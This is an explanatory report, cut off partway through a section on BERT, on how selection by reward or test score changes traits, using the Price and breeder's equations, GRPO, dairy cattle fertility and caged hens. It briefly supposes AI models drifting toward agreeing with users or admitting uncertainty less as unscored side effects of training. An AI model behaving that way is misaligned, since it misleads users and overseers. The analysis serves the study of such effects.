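# Which traits of AI models can be selected for by reward or test score, and which cannot

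## How selection on a score changes traits

Developers of AI models train a neural network on text, score the answers it produces and adjust it to produce more of what scored well. They also build several versions of a model and release the one with the best test results. Both practices are selection, which here means any step that makes high-scoring outputs or models more common. The score may be a reward, which is a number that a training program assigns to an answer, or a result on an evaluation, which is a test that developers run on a model. A trait is any property that can differ between individuals, whether or not anyone measures it. Examples are milk yield in cows, and skill at arithmetic, politeness and a habit of agreeing with the user in language models.

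Selection acts on the score, but developers usually want a trait that the score only approximates. They therefore need to work out how much of a gain in the score reflects a gain in that trait, and how the unscored traits change. Breeders faced the same questions with crops and livestock, as did evolutionary biologists with wild populations. Their formulas need only averages, spreads and correlations, so they also apply to models, even if training differs from breeding in other ways.

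### Where AI models undergo selection

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and an update to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) makes the rewarded answers more probable. The program can check some answers directly, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem. When it can't, as with an essay or a piece of advice, developers collect comparisons in which people or other models mark the better of two answers. They then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer the judges would prefer, and use that prediction as the reward.

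Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe one step of a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, say eight. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their average. The update then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the eight are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every answer counts as zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

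Selection also happens without further training. A developer who has saved fifty checkpoints (copies of a model's weights from different points in training), or trained twenty variants with different data and settings, can evaluate them all and keep the one with the highest score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This changes the mix of answers that reach users without changing the network.

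This report counts both updating a network's weights and picking one item from a pile as selection. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), a manuscript George Price wrote in about 1971 that was published after his death, gives a definition that covers both picking good apples, which yields a subset of the original apples, and breeding hens, which yields new animals. The definition pairs each member of the old population with whatever corresponds to it in the new one. The process is selection if the amounts in the new population depend non-randomly on some property of the old members. Keeping one checkpoint out of fifty fits, with an amount of one for the chosen checkpoint and zero for the others, but picking at random does not. Price also counted trial-and-error learning as selection.

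### The Price equation

Price's equation covers every case under this definition. Price (1970) published it for gene frequencies, and *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the general form in a few lines. The derivation for a language model is as follows.

Take all the possible answers to some set of prompts. Answer i has a share qᵢ of the total probability and a trait value zᵢ. A training step changes the share to qᵢ′. Write wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ for the factor by which the share grows or shrinks; biologists call this factor fitness. Shares add up to one both before and after the step, so the average of w, weighted by the old shares, is exactly 1. The trait value may change too, from zᵢ to zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average of the trait is Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), the old one was Σqᵢzᵢ, and the difference between them is

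Δz̄ = (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Since the average of w is 1, the bracket equals the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. That is the definition of a covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. With E standing for an average over the old shares, the result is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

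The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the reweighting, plus the average change in the trait itself, weighted by the new shares. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Price's non-genetic example was a course that some students fail. If the chance of passing depends on IQ and the course doesn't change IQs, the selection term alone gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enrol and those who finish. If the course also changes IQs, the transmission term must be added.

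Suppose now that each prompt contains a hint from the user, and that 40% of a model's answers follow the hint. Give an answer the trait value z = 1 if it follows the hint and z = 0 if it does not, so the average is 0.4. A training step makes every hint-following answer 1.5 times as probable (w = 1.5). Their share rises to 0.4 × 1.5, or 60%, and the share of the other answers falls from 60% to 40% (w = 2/3). The average of w times z is 0.6 and the product of the two averages is 1 × 0.4, so the covariance is 0.2. This accounts for the whole 20-point rise. The transmission term is zero because an answer that followed the hint before the step still follows it afterwards.

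Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for reward training and test it on small language models. They point out that transmission is zero for any trait that can be measured from the text alone. It can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, such as the strength of an internal signal, because an update can change how the network represents the same text.

The covariance in the equation is with w, the actual change in probability, and the reward matters only through w. In a neural network all answers depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more probable shifts the probabilities of many others, including answers to prompts that never came up in training. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) recasts many learning algorithms in Price's terms, including gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting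 weights in small steps. He makes the general point that w matches relative performance only if performance is the sole force acting on the shares. A trait with no correlation to the reward can therefore still covary with w and change.

### How much of a high score is real

Choosing among finished models brings in a difficulty that the hint example did not have, which is that part of any test score is luck. A variant may happen to get questions that suit it, or its randomly sampled answers may happen to come out well. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real and lasting differences. Breeders call the heritable share of variation in a trait its heritability, write it h², and use it in what they call the breeder's equation:

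R = h²S

Here S is how far the selected parents stand above the average of their generation, and R is how far their offspring stand above it. In one red deer population, females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives, so S was 1.37 days. The heritability of birth date was only 0.17, which means that most of the 1.37 days came from differences that mothers do not pass on. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* uses these figures to predict that births would move earlier by about a quarter of a day per generation, or 1.45 days over the 45 years of the study.

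When a developer selects among models, the counterpart of the offspring is the selected model on a fresh test or in later use, and the equation becomes true gain = reliability × score advantage.

The score advantage depends on how strictly one selects. Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the average score of the selected candidates exceeds the population average. When scores follow a bell curve and the population is large, keeping the top 20% gives an intensity of 1.4, the top 10% gives 1.76 and the top 5% gives 2.06. *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth* uses these values for clover families. Picking the best of 20 candidates gives an expected intensity of 1.87, slightly lower than keeping the top 5% of a large population. The expected intensity rises slowly with more candidates, to 2.51 for the best of 100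 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, on a test with reliability 0.5. The winner's expected lead over the average variant is 1.87 × 4, or about 7.5 points. Because the reliability is 0.5, its expected true lead is only half of that, about 3.7 points. This happens even when the test is unbiased and nobody cheats, because the top scorer is likely to be both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to other tests.

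*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists the breeder's equation among the theorems that follow from the Price equation. If the test score is the trait and Δz is the difference between a variant's first score and its retest score, the selection term is the winner's 7.5-point lead. The transmission term is the drop on the retest, which cancels half of that lead.

Breeders often work with accuracy, the correlation between a score and the trait it measures. Accuracy is the square root of reliability, as *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis* notes for hens, so the example's reliability of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.707. The same gain can then be calculated as selection intensity × accuracy × the standard deviation of the true trait. The example's scores have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 16, and half of that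 comes from real differences in the trait. The true standard deviation is therefore the square root of 8, or 2.83 points, and the gain is again 3.7.

The formula can be used to calculate how much selection improves with better testing. Suppose the developer runs the test four times on each variant and averages the results. The real variance stays at 8, the variance due to luck falls from 8 to 2, and reliability rises to 0.8. Because the averaged scores vary less, the winner's apparent lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.9, but its expected true lead grows from 3.7 to 4.7. To get the same expected true lead with a single run per variant, the developer would have to train nearly 70 variants instead of 20.

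Repeating a measurement averages out only the luck that changes between repeats. In the hen study, a typical father had 53 daughters spread over 6 cages. The chance effects of individual hens average out over all 53 daughters, but the effects of good or bad cages average out over only six cages. Running a model repeatedly on the same few questions has the same limit, because the luck of which questions were chosen is the same in every run.

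The breeder's equation also assumes a single population in which the score tracks the true value equally well for every candidate. In *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024) note that this assumption often fails in practice, for instance when breeders have tested one family of plants in more places or years than another. For example, two variants might come from groups with the same average, with one scoring 10 points above it on a test with reliability 0.5 and the other scoring 8 points above it after longer testing, with reliability 0.8. Multiplying each lead by its reliability gives expected true leads of 5 and 6.4 points, so the lower scorer is the better choice. Melchinger and colleagues prove that a single cut-off gives the largest gain if breeders first shrink the scores this way, whereas with raw averages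 the best cut-off differs from family to family.

### Traits that nobody scored

Price imagined a prospector who picks ore samples by the gold that he can see. If gold and silver occur together in the rock, the silver content of his collection rises as well, although he cannot recognize silver. Breeders call such a change a correlated response. In its simplest form,

change in the unscored trait = correlation with the score × selection intensity

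where the change comes out in standard deviations of the unscored trait. Go back to the 20 variants, and suppose that some trait outside the test, perhaps readiness to admit uncertainty, correlates at −0.3 with the test score. Picking the top scorer lowers the expected level of that trait by 0.3 × 1.87, or 0.56 of its standard deviation. That is a move from the middle of the group to about the 29th percentile, and the test results contain no sign of it.

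The −0.3 is a correlation with the observed score, which includes luck. Breeders more often have an estimate of the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the heritable parts of two traits. Luck in the score affects neither part, so the calculation must also include accuracy. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* multiplies intensity by accuracy and by the genetic correlation. A more reliable test therefore increases both the wanted gain and the side effect. If −0.3 were a correlation between true traits, the expected fall in the example would be 0.40 standard deviations with a single test run and 0.50 with the average of four runs.

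These are averages over many such choices. The winner's trait level varies around −0.56 almost as much as the trait varies among all the variants, and in roughly 28% of cases the winner would have more of the trait than the average variant. A developer who picks one model once may be lucky. But reward training repeats the selection over many updates and answers, so chance effects tend to cancel, while a small covariance that keeps the same sign adds up.

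Soubki and colleagues demonstrate the build-up in a simulation that uses a table of probabilities instead of a language model. The table covers 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of a reward, and either has or lacks a trait that doesn't affect the reward. The researchers varied how often the trait occurred in high-quality answers, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates under the same reward rule. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. They call this "trait hitchhiking". The Price equation also reproduced the curves, but that result is less informative because every term can be computed exactly in a finite table, which guarantees a match.

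### What selection needs, and what the equations leave open

Price and Gardner both rewrite the selection covariance as the slope of w against the trait times the variance of the trait. In the hint example, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the slope is 1.5 − 2/3 ≈ 0.83, so the product is 0.2, as before. If either factor is zero, selection does not change the trait's average.

Selection on a score can change a trait only if the trait varies. If every answer follows the hint, or none does, rewards can't favour one behaviour over the other. Rare behaviours pose nearly the same problem. With 64 prompts per update and eight answers to each, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers appears about once in twenty updates, and it can't be rewarded or penalised until it appears. The score also has to vary with the trait, either directly or through something correlated with it. If two variants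 differ in honesty but get identical scores, selection won't favour either.

Selection on a score keeps working only if the score stays linked to the trait under that selection. Strong selection picks candidates from the extremes, where there are few observations and a correlation measured among ordinary candidates may weaken or reverse. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, notes that the breeder's equation relies strongly on the assumption that parents' unobservable genetic values follow a bell curve. A link can also depend on circumstances. When the deer researchers looked only at females that died of natural causes, the breeder's equation predicted that births would come 2.04 days earlier over the study period. For females that people had culled, it predicted that births would come 0.11 days later, with a margin of error that easily included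 zero.

The Price equation does not help predict such a break, because it is an identity and holds whatever happens. After the share of hint-following answers has risen from 40% to 60%, the equation does not give the next value. If followers keep their relative advantage of 2.25 to 1 (1.5 divided by two-thirds), the share rises to 77% and then 88%. If the hints turn out to be mostly wrong and followers are rewarded less than other answers, the share falls. The equation will hold in either case. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* uses the usual name for this gap, dynamical insufficiency. The covariance may be different in the next generation, and the equation does not supply its new value.

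Some critics conclude that the Price equation is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner cites, compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child new to football needs exactly that information, and that the equation's real use is as a general definition of selection. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price himself told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. Gardner's argument seems stronger for someone auditing a training run, because splitting an observed change into reweighting and everything else is useful even after the fact. Soubki and colleagues claim only that the equation provides this kind of accounting.

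A forecast needs further assumptions. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* sets out when they suffice. If a population contains only two types, such as answers that follow a hint and answers that ignore it, the average determines the whole distribution, so one can run the calculation forward, given a rule for how w depends on type. For a trait that varies continuously, assuming a bell curve is a simple way to get the same result. The breeder's equation does forecast, but it too needs assumptions: the reliability estimate is correct, the candidates come from one population, and the straight-line relation holds as far out as the selected candidates. The estimates need checking again after a round of selection, because selection has changed the population they came from.

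## Dairy cows bred for milk and hens bred for eggs

The Holstein, the black-and-white breed that gives most of the milk in the United States, became less fertile while breeders selected for milk yield. Between 1964 and 2004, the average annual yield per cow rose 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and the time a cow needed to conceive increased by about 30 days. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report both trends in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* and note that the country had no genetic evaluation of fertility until 2003.

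Farmers also changed how they fed, housed and inseminated cows in those decades, so the two trends alone don't prove that selection caused the decline. Better evidence comes from the University of Minnesota, which from 1964 kept two lines of Holsteins under the same management, one continuously selected for milk and the other unselected. The unselected line kept its original milk yield and fertility, while the selected line followed the national trend in both, so farm conditions can't be the main cause.

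Ma and colleagues also used the unselected cows as a sample of the old Holstein genome. They compared it with modern cows at 45,878 markers, positions where the DNA of cattle commonly differs by a single letter. At about 40% of the markers, the frequency of a given letter had shifted by at least 10 percentage points, roughly the largest gap they found between two groups of modern cows. They identified 234 regions with strong signs of selection, and 125 of these contained or lay near genes with a known role in fertility. Some overlap was likely by chance, because so much of the genome was involved. The effects of the variants are more informative. Variants that raised milk yield tended to lower fertility, and this negative correlation was stronger in the regions with fertility genes than across all markers. Selection had not driven any variant to a frequency of 100%, so breeders still had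 the variation they needed to reverse the decline in fertility.

### Why fertility was slow to improve

American breeders measure fertility as daughter pregnancy rate. The trade magazine Hoard's Dairyman defines it as the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in a given period, normally 21 days. Ag Proud, another trade publication, equates one extra point with about four fewer "days open", the days between a calving and the next pregnancy. On that scale, the 30-day decline is seven or eight points.

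Most differences in fertility between cows come from feeding, illness, the timing of insemination and luck. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* puts the heritability of fertility traits at 1 to 10%. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) puts the heritability of milk yield at 20 to 35%. The first paper also gives a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and days open, the number of days from calving to conception.

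These figures show how fertility could decline so steadily despite its low heritability. If a breeder selects cows on their own records, the accuracy of selection is the square root of the trait's heritability. With heritabilities of 0.30 for milk and 0.04 for fertility, the accuracy is 0.55 for milk and 0.20 for fertility. Selecting on milk alone then raises milk by 0.55 genetic standard deviations (the standard deviation of the heritable part of the trait) for each unit of selection intensity. By the correlated-response formula, it also worsens fertility by 0.55 times the size of the genetic correlation, 0.35, which is 0.19 genetic standard deviations. Selecting on fertility alone would improve it by only 0.20. The side effect is nearly as large as this direct improvement because it depends on the accuracy of the milk records, which is much higher than that of the fertility records. Reversing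 the decline would therefore take about as many generations of selecting on fertility alone as it took to cause it by selecting on milk.

Breeders can raise the accuracy by averaging over relatives. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes an early rule by the geneticist Jay Lush, in which the weight on the family average rises as heritability falls, because averaging cancels environmental effects. For a bull, the usual family is his daughters. Each daughter gets half her genes from him, and if the daughters are otherwise unrelated and live in independent conditions, the reliability of their average as a measure of the bull is

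reliability = n / (n + k), with k = (4 − h²)/h²

where n is the number of daughters. With the heritabilities above, k is about 12 for milk and 99 for fertility. Records on 50 daughters give a reliability of 0.80 for milk but only 0.34 for fertility. To reach 0.80 for fertility, the breeder would need nearly 400 daughters.

### Weighing several traits in one index

Norway included a fertility measure in its national breeding goal in 1972, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2003. The American index, Net Merit, weights traits by their expected effect on a cow's lifetime profit. By one estimate, the genetic decline in the fertility of American cows nearly stopped after 1994, perhaps because breeders had begun to select for productive life, the time a cow stays in the herd. Farmers often cull cows that fail to conceive, so cows that stay longer tend to be fertile. *Impact of Genetic Selection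 on Female Fertility* lists selection on productive life and body condition as indirect ways to improve fertility, alongside direct selection on pregnancy rate.

H. Fairfield Smith developed the theory of the selection index for plants in 1936, and Lanoy Hazel extended it to livestock in 1943. The breeder first decides what a given improvement in each trait is worth, then calculates the weights for the observed scores that best predict an animal's total genetic value. These weights differ from the values the breeder assigned because some scores are more reliable than others and each score carries some information about the other traits.

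Suppose that breeders score bulls for milk with an accuracy of 0.9 and for daughter fertility with an accuracy of 0.6, which is roughly what 50 daughters provide. The genetic correlation between milk and fertility is −0.35, and the chance errors in the two scores are unrelated. One genetic standard deviation of milk is worth $200 and one of fertility is worth $100, or 2 and 1 in units of $100. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations, their covariances with total value are

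milk score: 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9 × (−0.35) = 1.485

fertility score: 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 × (−0.35) = 0.18

The correlation between the two scores is 0.9 × 0.6 × (−0.35), or −0.189. The best weights, b₁ for milk and b₂ for fertility, solve two equations:

b₁ − 0.189b₂ = 1.485

−0.189b₁ + b₂ = 0.18

The solution is b₁ = 1.58 and b₂ = 0.48. The fertility score gets less than a third of the weight of the milk score, although fertility is worth half as much as milk. The table below gives the expected changes, in genetic standard deviations per unit of selection intensity, for this index and four alternatives.

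| Breeding goal | Accuracy of fertility score | Change in milk | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk only | Not used | +0.90 | −0.32 |
| Fertility worth half as much as milk | 0.6 | +0.85 | −0.13 |
| Fertility worth half as much as milk | 0.8 | +0.81 | 0.00 |
| Fertility worth as much as milk | 0.6 | +0.65 | +0.12 |
| Fertility worth as much as milk | 0.8 | +0.54 | +0.36 |

In the second row, fertility keeps falling even though the breeder values and scores it. Raising the accuracy of the fertility score from 0.6 to 0.8 stops the fall without changing the goal, and lowers the result for milk by only 0.04. The same arithmetic applies when a developer ranks language models by a weighted average of several tests. A trait that has its own test can still decline if that test is unreliable or has little weight.

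Selection on an index can also keep the frequency of a gene variant steady. One variant of the gene DGAT1 raises a cow's fat yield but lowers her yield of milk and protein. Its effect on milk production is among the largest known, yet Ma and colleagues found that its frequency had changed little since the mid-1980s. They attribute this to breeders selecting for fat, milk and protein together, so that the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

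### Predicting fertility from DNA

Testing a bull through his daughters is slow and expensive. The daughters must be born, grow up, calve and conceive again before their fertility records are complete. Bulls produce no milk, so breeders also have to use daughters to judge them on milk yield. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed* cites this indirect measurement and the long time between generations as reasons dairy cattle suited selection based on DNA.

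Theo Meuwissen, Ben Hayes and Mike Goddard set out the method in 2001, in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*. Breeders begin with a reference population, a large group of animals with both DNA data and measured traits. They estimate the effect of every marker on the trait at the same time. They can then score a newborn calf from a DNA sample by adding up the estimated effects of the variants it carries:

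predicted value = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₘβₘ

Here m is the number of markers, xⱼ is the number of copies of a given variant at marker j (0, 1 or 2) and βⱼ is its estimated effect. Breeders can use the method without knowing what any gene does. A marker is useful if it lies close enough to a gene affecting the trait that cattle usually inherit the two together.

There are usually far more marker effects to estimate than measured animals, so an ordinary regression has no unique solution. In their simulation, Meuwissen and colleagues first kept only the largest apparent effects. This method overestimated those effects, for the same reason that the top score among many models is partly due to luck, and it predicted the genetic values of the next generation with an accuracy of only 0.32. Keeping all the effects but shrinking them towards zero raised the accuracy to 0.73, and allowing some stretches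 of DNA to matter much more than others raised it to 0.85.

The United States published its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009, and *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most matings used bulls that had only a genomic evaluation. The first DNA chip used for these evaluations read 54,001 markers. A DNA score for a young bull is less accurate than a good daughter test but available much sooner. Annual progress is proportional to accuracy divided by the length of a generation. A daughter test with an accuracy of 0.9 and a seven-year generation gives 0.9/7, or about 0.13. A DNA test with an accuracy of 0.7 and a generation of two and a half years gives 0.7/2.5, or 0.28, which is more than double.

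García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the effect on American Holsteins seven years after the change. The average age of a new breeding bull's father when the bull was born had fallen from about 7 years to less than 2.5. Annual genetic gains in milk, fat and protein yield were 50 to 100% higher than before. For fertility, productive life and udder health, which have low heritability, the gains were three to four times as large, and the genetic trend went from close to zero to clearly favourable. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control line. But fertility had already been part of the national index for about six years by 2009, so faster and more accurate selection seems a more likely cause than the new goal alone.

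By 2018 the national decline in pregnancy rate had reversed. *Can Genomics be Used* (2018) describes a partial recovery, with no apparent slowdown in the growth of milk yield per cow. A later account in the trade publication The Bullvine reports that genetic progress has sped up four- to fifteenfold for traits with low heritability, and that overall genetic progress has risen from $40 to $85 per cow per year.

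A genetic correlation of −0.35 with milk yield leaves plenty of room for fertility to recover. The square of the correlation is 0.12, so only 12% of the genetic variation in fertility is associated with milk yield, and breeders can select on the rest. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* reports, for example, markers associated with higher pregnancy rates but not with lower production.

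### Why the predictions need new measurements

A genomic prediction works like a reward model. Breeders fit it to animals they have measured, then use it to score animals they haven't. It becomes less accurate as the scored animals differ more from the measured ones. When Meuwissen and colleagues stopped adding new records in their simulation, accuracy declined over successive generations.

One cause is recombination, the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes when an animal forms eggs or sperm. If recombination separates a marker from the relevant gene in 1% of cases per generation, about 90% of their statistical association remains after ten generations. If it separates them in 10% of cases, only about 35% remains. Modern chips usually include markers very near each gene, but much of the predictions' accuracy comes from long stretches of DNA that close relatives share, and recombination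 breaks these up quickly. Predictions are therefore more accurate for a calf whose parents are in the reference population than for that calf's great-grandchildren.

Selection adds to the problem by making variants with large estimated gains more common. Later candidates then differ less in these variants, so a growing share of the remaining variation comes from genes whose effects the markers capture poorly. Selection can also change the relationships between traits, because it changes how common each variant is. Rauw and colleagues, citing a standard genetics textbook, point out that genetic correlations depend strongly on these frequencies.

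Breeders keep the DNA test accurate by adding recent animals to the reference population and re-estimating the genetic effects. This requires records of the animals' traits as well as their DNA. If farms stopped recording pregnancies because a DNA test was cheaper, they would gradually lose the data that keep the test accurate. Shorter generations make it harder to update the test in time, because a young bull may already have grandsons being used for breeding by the time his own daughters have complete fertility records.

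### The mutation that Chief carried

Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters, half a million granddaughters and more than two million great-granddaughters. Breeders valued him because his daughters gave so much milk. He also carried one copy of a mutation in APAF1, a gene involved in the controlled cell death that embryos need to develop normally. Animals with one faulty copy are healthy, but an embryo that inherits a faulty copy from each parent dies in the womb.

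The mutation had no effect on milk yield. It spread because breeders wanted the other genes of a bull that carried it. It was hard to detect from fertility records. If 10% of bulls and 10% of cows are carriers and mate at random, both parents carry the mutation in 1% of matings. A quarter of those embryos die, so one pregnancy in 400 is lost, and a farmer would see each loss only as a cow that needed another insemination.

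Large DNA databases made a different test possible. Suppose a stretch of DNA has a frequency of 5% and researchers examine 40,000 live animals. With random mating, they should find two copies in 0.05² × 40,000, or 100, of them. If they find none, animals with two copies are probably dying before anyone can test them. In 2011 Paul VanRaden and colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture used this approach to find several harmful stretches of DNA in dairy cattle, and traced one of them to Chief. In 2016 Adams and colleagues identified the APAF1 mutation and estimated that it had caused about 525,000 lost pregnancies worldwide at a cost of some $420 million, compared with roughly $30 billion in extra milk from Chief's genes. Breeders can now test for the mutation and avoid mating two carriers, so they can keep his useful genes without the losses.

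A harmful mutation can still spread unnoticed under genomic selection. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding of North American Holsteins, measured from long stretches of DNA that are identical on both chromosomes of a pair, rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. As more cattle descend from the same few bulls, a calf is more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful mutation that nobody has found yet.

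### Side effects in other farm animals

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on the side effects of selection for production. The largest effects were in chickens bred for meat, which breeders had selected intensely and almost solely for body weight at a fixed age. In one comparison, 9.7% of a commercial strain from 1991 had died by 42 days, compared with 2.2% of an unselected strain from 1957. A disorder of leg-bone growth affected 47.5% of the 1991 strain and 1.2% of the 1957 strain. The two strains did not descend from the same population, so ancestry may explain some of the difference.

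Turkeys bred for large breast muscles became so heavy that males injured the hens when mating. Producers switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight. An experiment compared boars selected for fast lean growth with unselected boars. Among the selected boars, 29.5% had weak front legs and 41.5% had weak hind legs, compared with 18.4% and 28.1% of the unselected boars.

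The results for dairy cattle were less consistent. One selection experiment found 217 days open in high-yielding cows and 74 in the comparison line, but it included only 20 cows. Another, with more than 1,000 observations of Jersey cows, found 110 days compared with 99. A third, with 625 observations of Holsteins, found no significant difference in the trend. Estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and days open ranged from 0.15 to 0.68. Most correlations between milk yield and udder infection were positive, but one was −0.40.

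Part of this disagreement comes from how farms collect data. Farmers may give a high-yielding cow more chances to conceive before they cull her, and many data sets contain only cows that conceived. In a study of pigs, leaving out the animals that failed to breed changed the result. The study looked for a genetic link between fast, lean growth and the time a sow takes to breed again after weaning a litter. The researchers found no clear link when they used only sows that bred again. When they included sows culled after a normal litter and counted them as having failed to breed, the link was consistently unfavourable and mostly significant.

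The correlation between milk yield and fertility may also have changed over time. Rauw and colleagues cite a review that found little or no association in data from before 1970, while studies after 1975 increasingly reported a conflict. They explain such a change with resource allocation theory. According to this theory, an animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so it can increase two traits together only until that supply runs short, after which more for one trait means less for the other. High-yielding cows in early lactation often use more energy than they eat and draw on their body fat to make milk, which can delay ovulation.

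In this theory, an animal's overall fitness is the product of components, such as survival and reproduction, that share a fixed total of resources. If an animal has ten units to divide between those two, an even split gives a fitness of 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of eight and two gives 8 × 2 = 16. Natural selection tends to keep such traits near a balance. Breeders shift the balance towards production, and Rauw and colleagues expect the traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first.

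The review collected undesirable effects by design, so it doesn't show how often selection has none. It says that favourable side effects probably exist as well. Its evidence is most convincing for meat chickens, which breeders selected most intensely and for the fewest traits. The evidence is weaker for cattle and pigs, which breeders selected less intensely, for more traits and over fewer generations.

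### Hens in shared cages

All the traits so far belong to the animal that breeders score. A hen in a shared cage can also reduce the output of other hens, by pecking them or keeping them from the feed. If breeders test each hen alone, they can't tell from her record whether she would harm cage mates. If they test hens together but keep the best individuals, they may favor hens that harm the others.

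Geneticists describe this by dividing genetic effects into a direct effect on the animal's own performance and a social effect on each of its companions. Suppose that aggression makes a hen lay 10 more eggs a year but makes each of her eight cage mates lay 2 fewer. In any mixed cage, the aggressive hens lay more than the calm ones, so selection on individual records favours aggression. But each aggressive hen lowers the cage's total by 8 × 2 − 10, or 6 eggs, so selection on cage totals favours calm hens from the start. If every hen is aggressive, each gains 10 eggs from her own aggression, loses 16 to that of the others, and lays 6 fewer than a hen in an all-calm cage.

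In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir selected White Leghorn hens by whole cage (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed the daughters of each father together, nine to a cage according to a later review, and kept or rejected each family as a group. For comparison, he housed an unselected line of about the same size in one-bird cages.

| Measure over a year | Early selected line | Generation 6 |
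|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68% (generation 2) | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Laying rate per day | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the death rate in shared cages was about as low as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Muir suggested that breeders might no longer need to trim the beaks of such hens, which is commonly done to limit pecking injuries. The number of eggs per hen housed is roughly the days survived multiplied by the laying rate. Survival roughly doubled while the laying rate rose by about a third, so most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer.

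Housing relatives together probably helped, because selection on groups requires groups that differ. In cages filled at random, the differences between individual hens mostly average out. With nine unrelated hens per cage, the genetic variance between cage averages is one-ninth of the variance between individuals. Half-sisters tend to be alike, so with nine of them per cage the fraction rises to one-third, which gives the breeder three times as much variance between cages to select on.

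The unselected hens in Muir's experiment lived alone. Without an unselected line in shared cages, the experiment could not show how much of the fall in deaths came from better conditions in later years. It also had no line selected on individuals for comparison. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarizes an experiment with Japanese quail that included such a line. The researchers selected two lines for body weight while restricting access to feed. In one line they counted each bird's genetic effects on its companions as well as on itself, and in the other only the effects on itself.

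After 23 cycles of selection, weight in the first line had risen by 0.52 ± 0.25 grams per hatch. In the second line, weight had not responded, and deaths had increased by 0.32 ± 0.15 per hatch. There, selection had probably improved the birds' own capacity for growth but made them more harmful to the birds around them, and the two effects cancelled. The margins are wide, but a later experiment on the same population confirmed the pattern. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports similar contrasts in other species. Selection on groups changed population size in flour beetles and leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis*, while selection on individuals changed neither.

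Scoring whole groups gives the breeder less information, because nine hens produce one score to select on instead of nine. Breeders can recover some of this information by estimating direct and social effects separately, as the quail researchers did, or by testing relatives in several settings. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* describes a programme that records hens in single cages, in group cages and under practical conditions. For one laying period it lists a genetic gain of 0.497 in single cages but only 0.199 in group cages, so a breeder who tested hens only in single cages would have overestimated the gain for hens in groups.

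## One hundred language models with the same test score

Selecting cows for milk also changed their fertility because the two traits are correlated. A trait that is not correlated with the test score can differ widely between models with nearly the same score. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) documented such a case with 100 training runs of one model.

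They used BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that is very small by current standards. Every run started from the same copy of BERT, already trained on a large amount of text. The researchers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on one task from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, which here were the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

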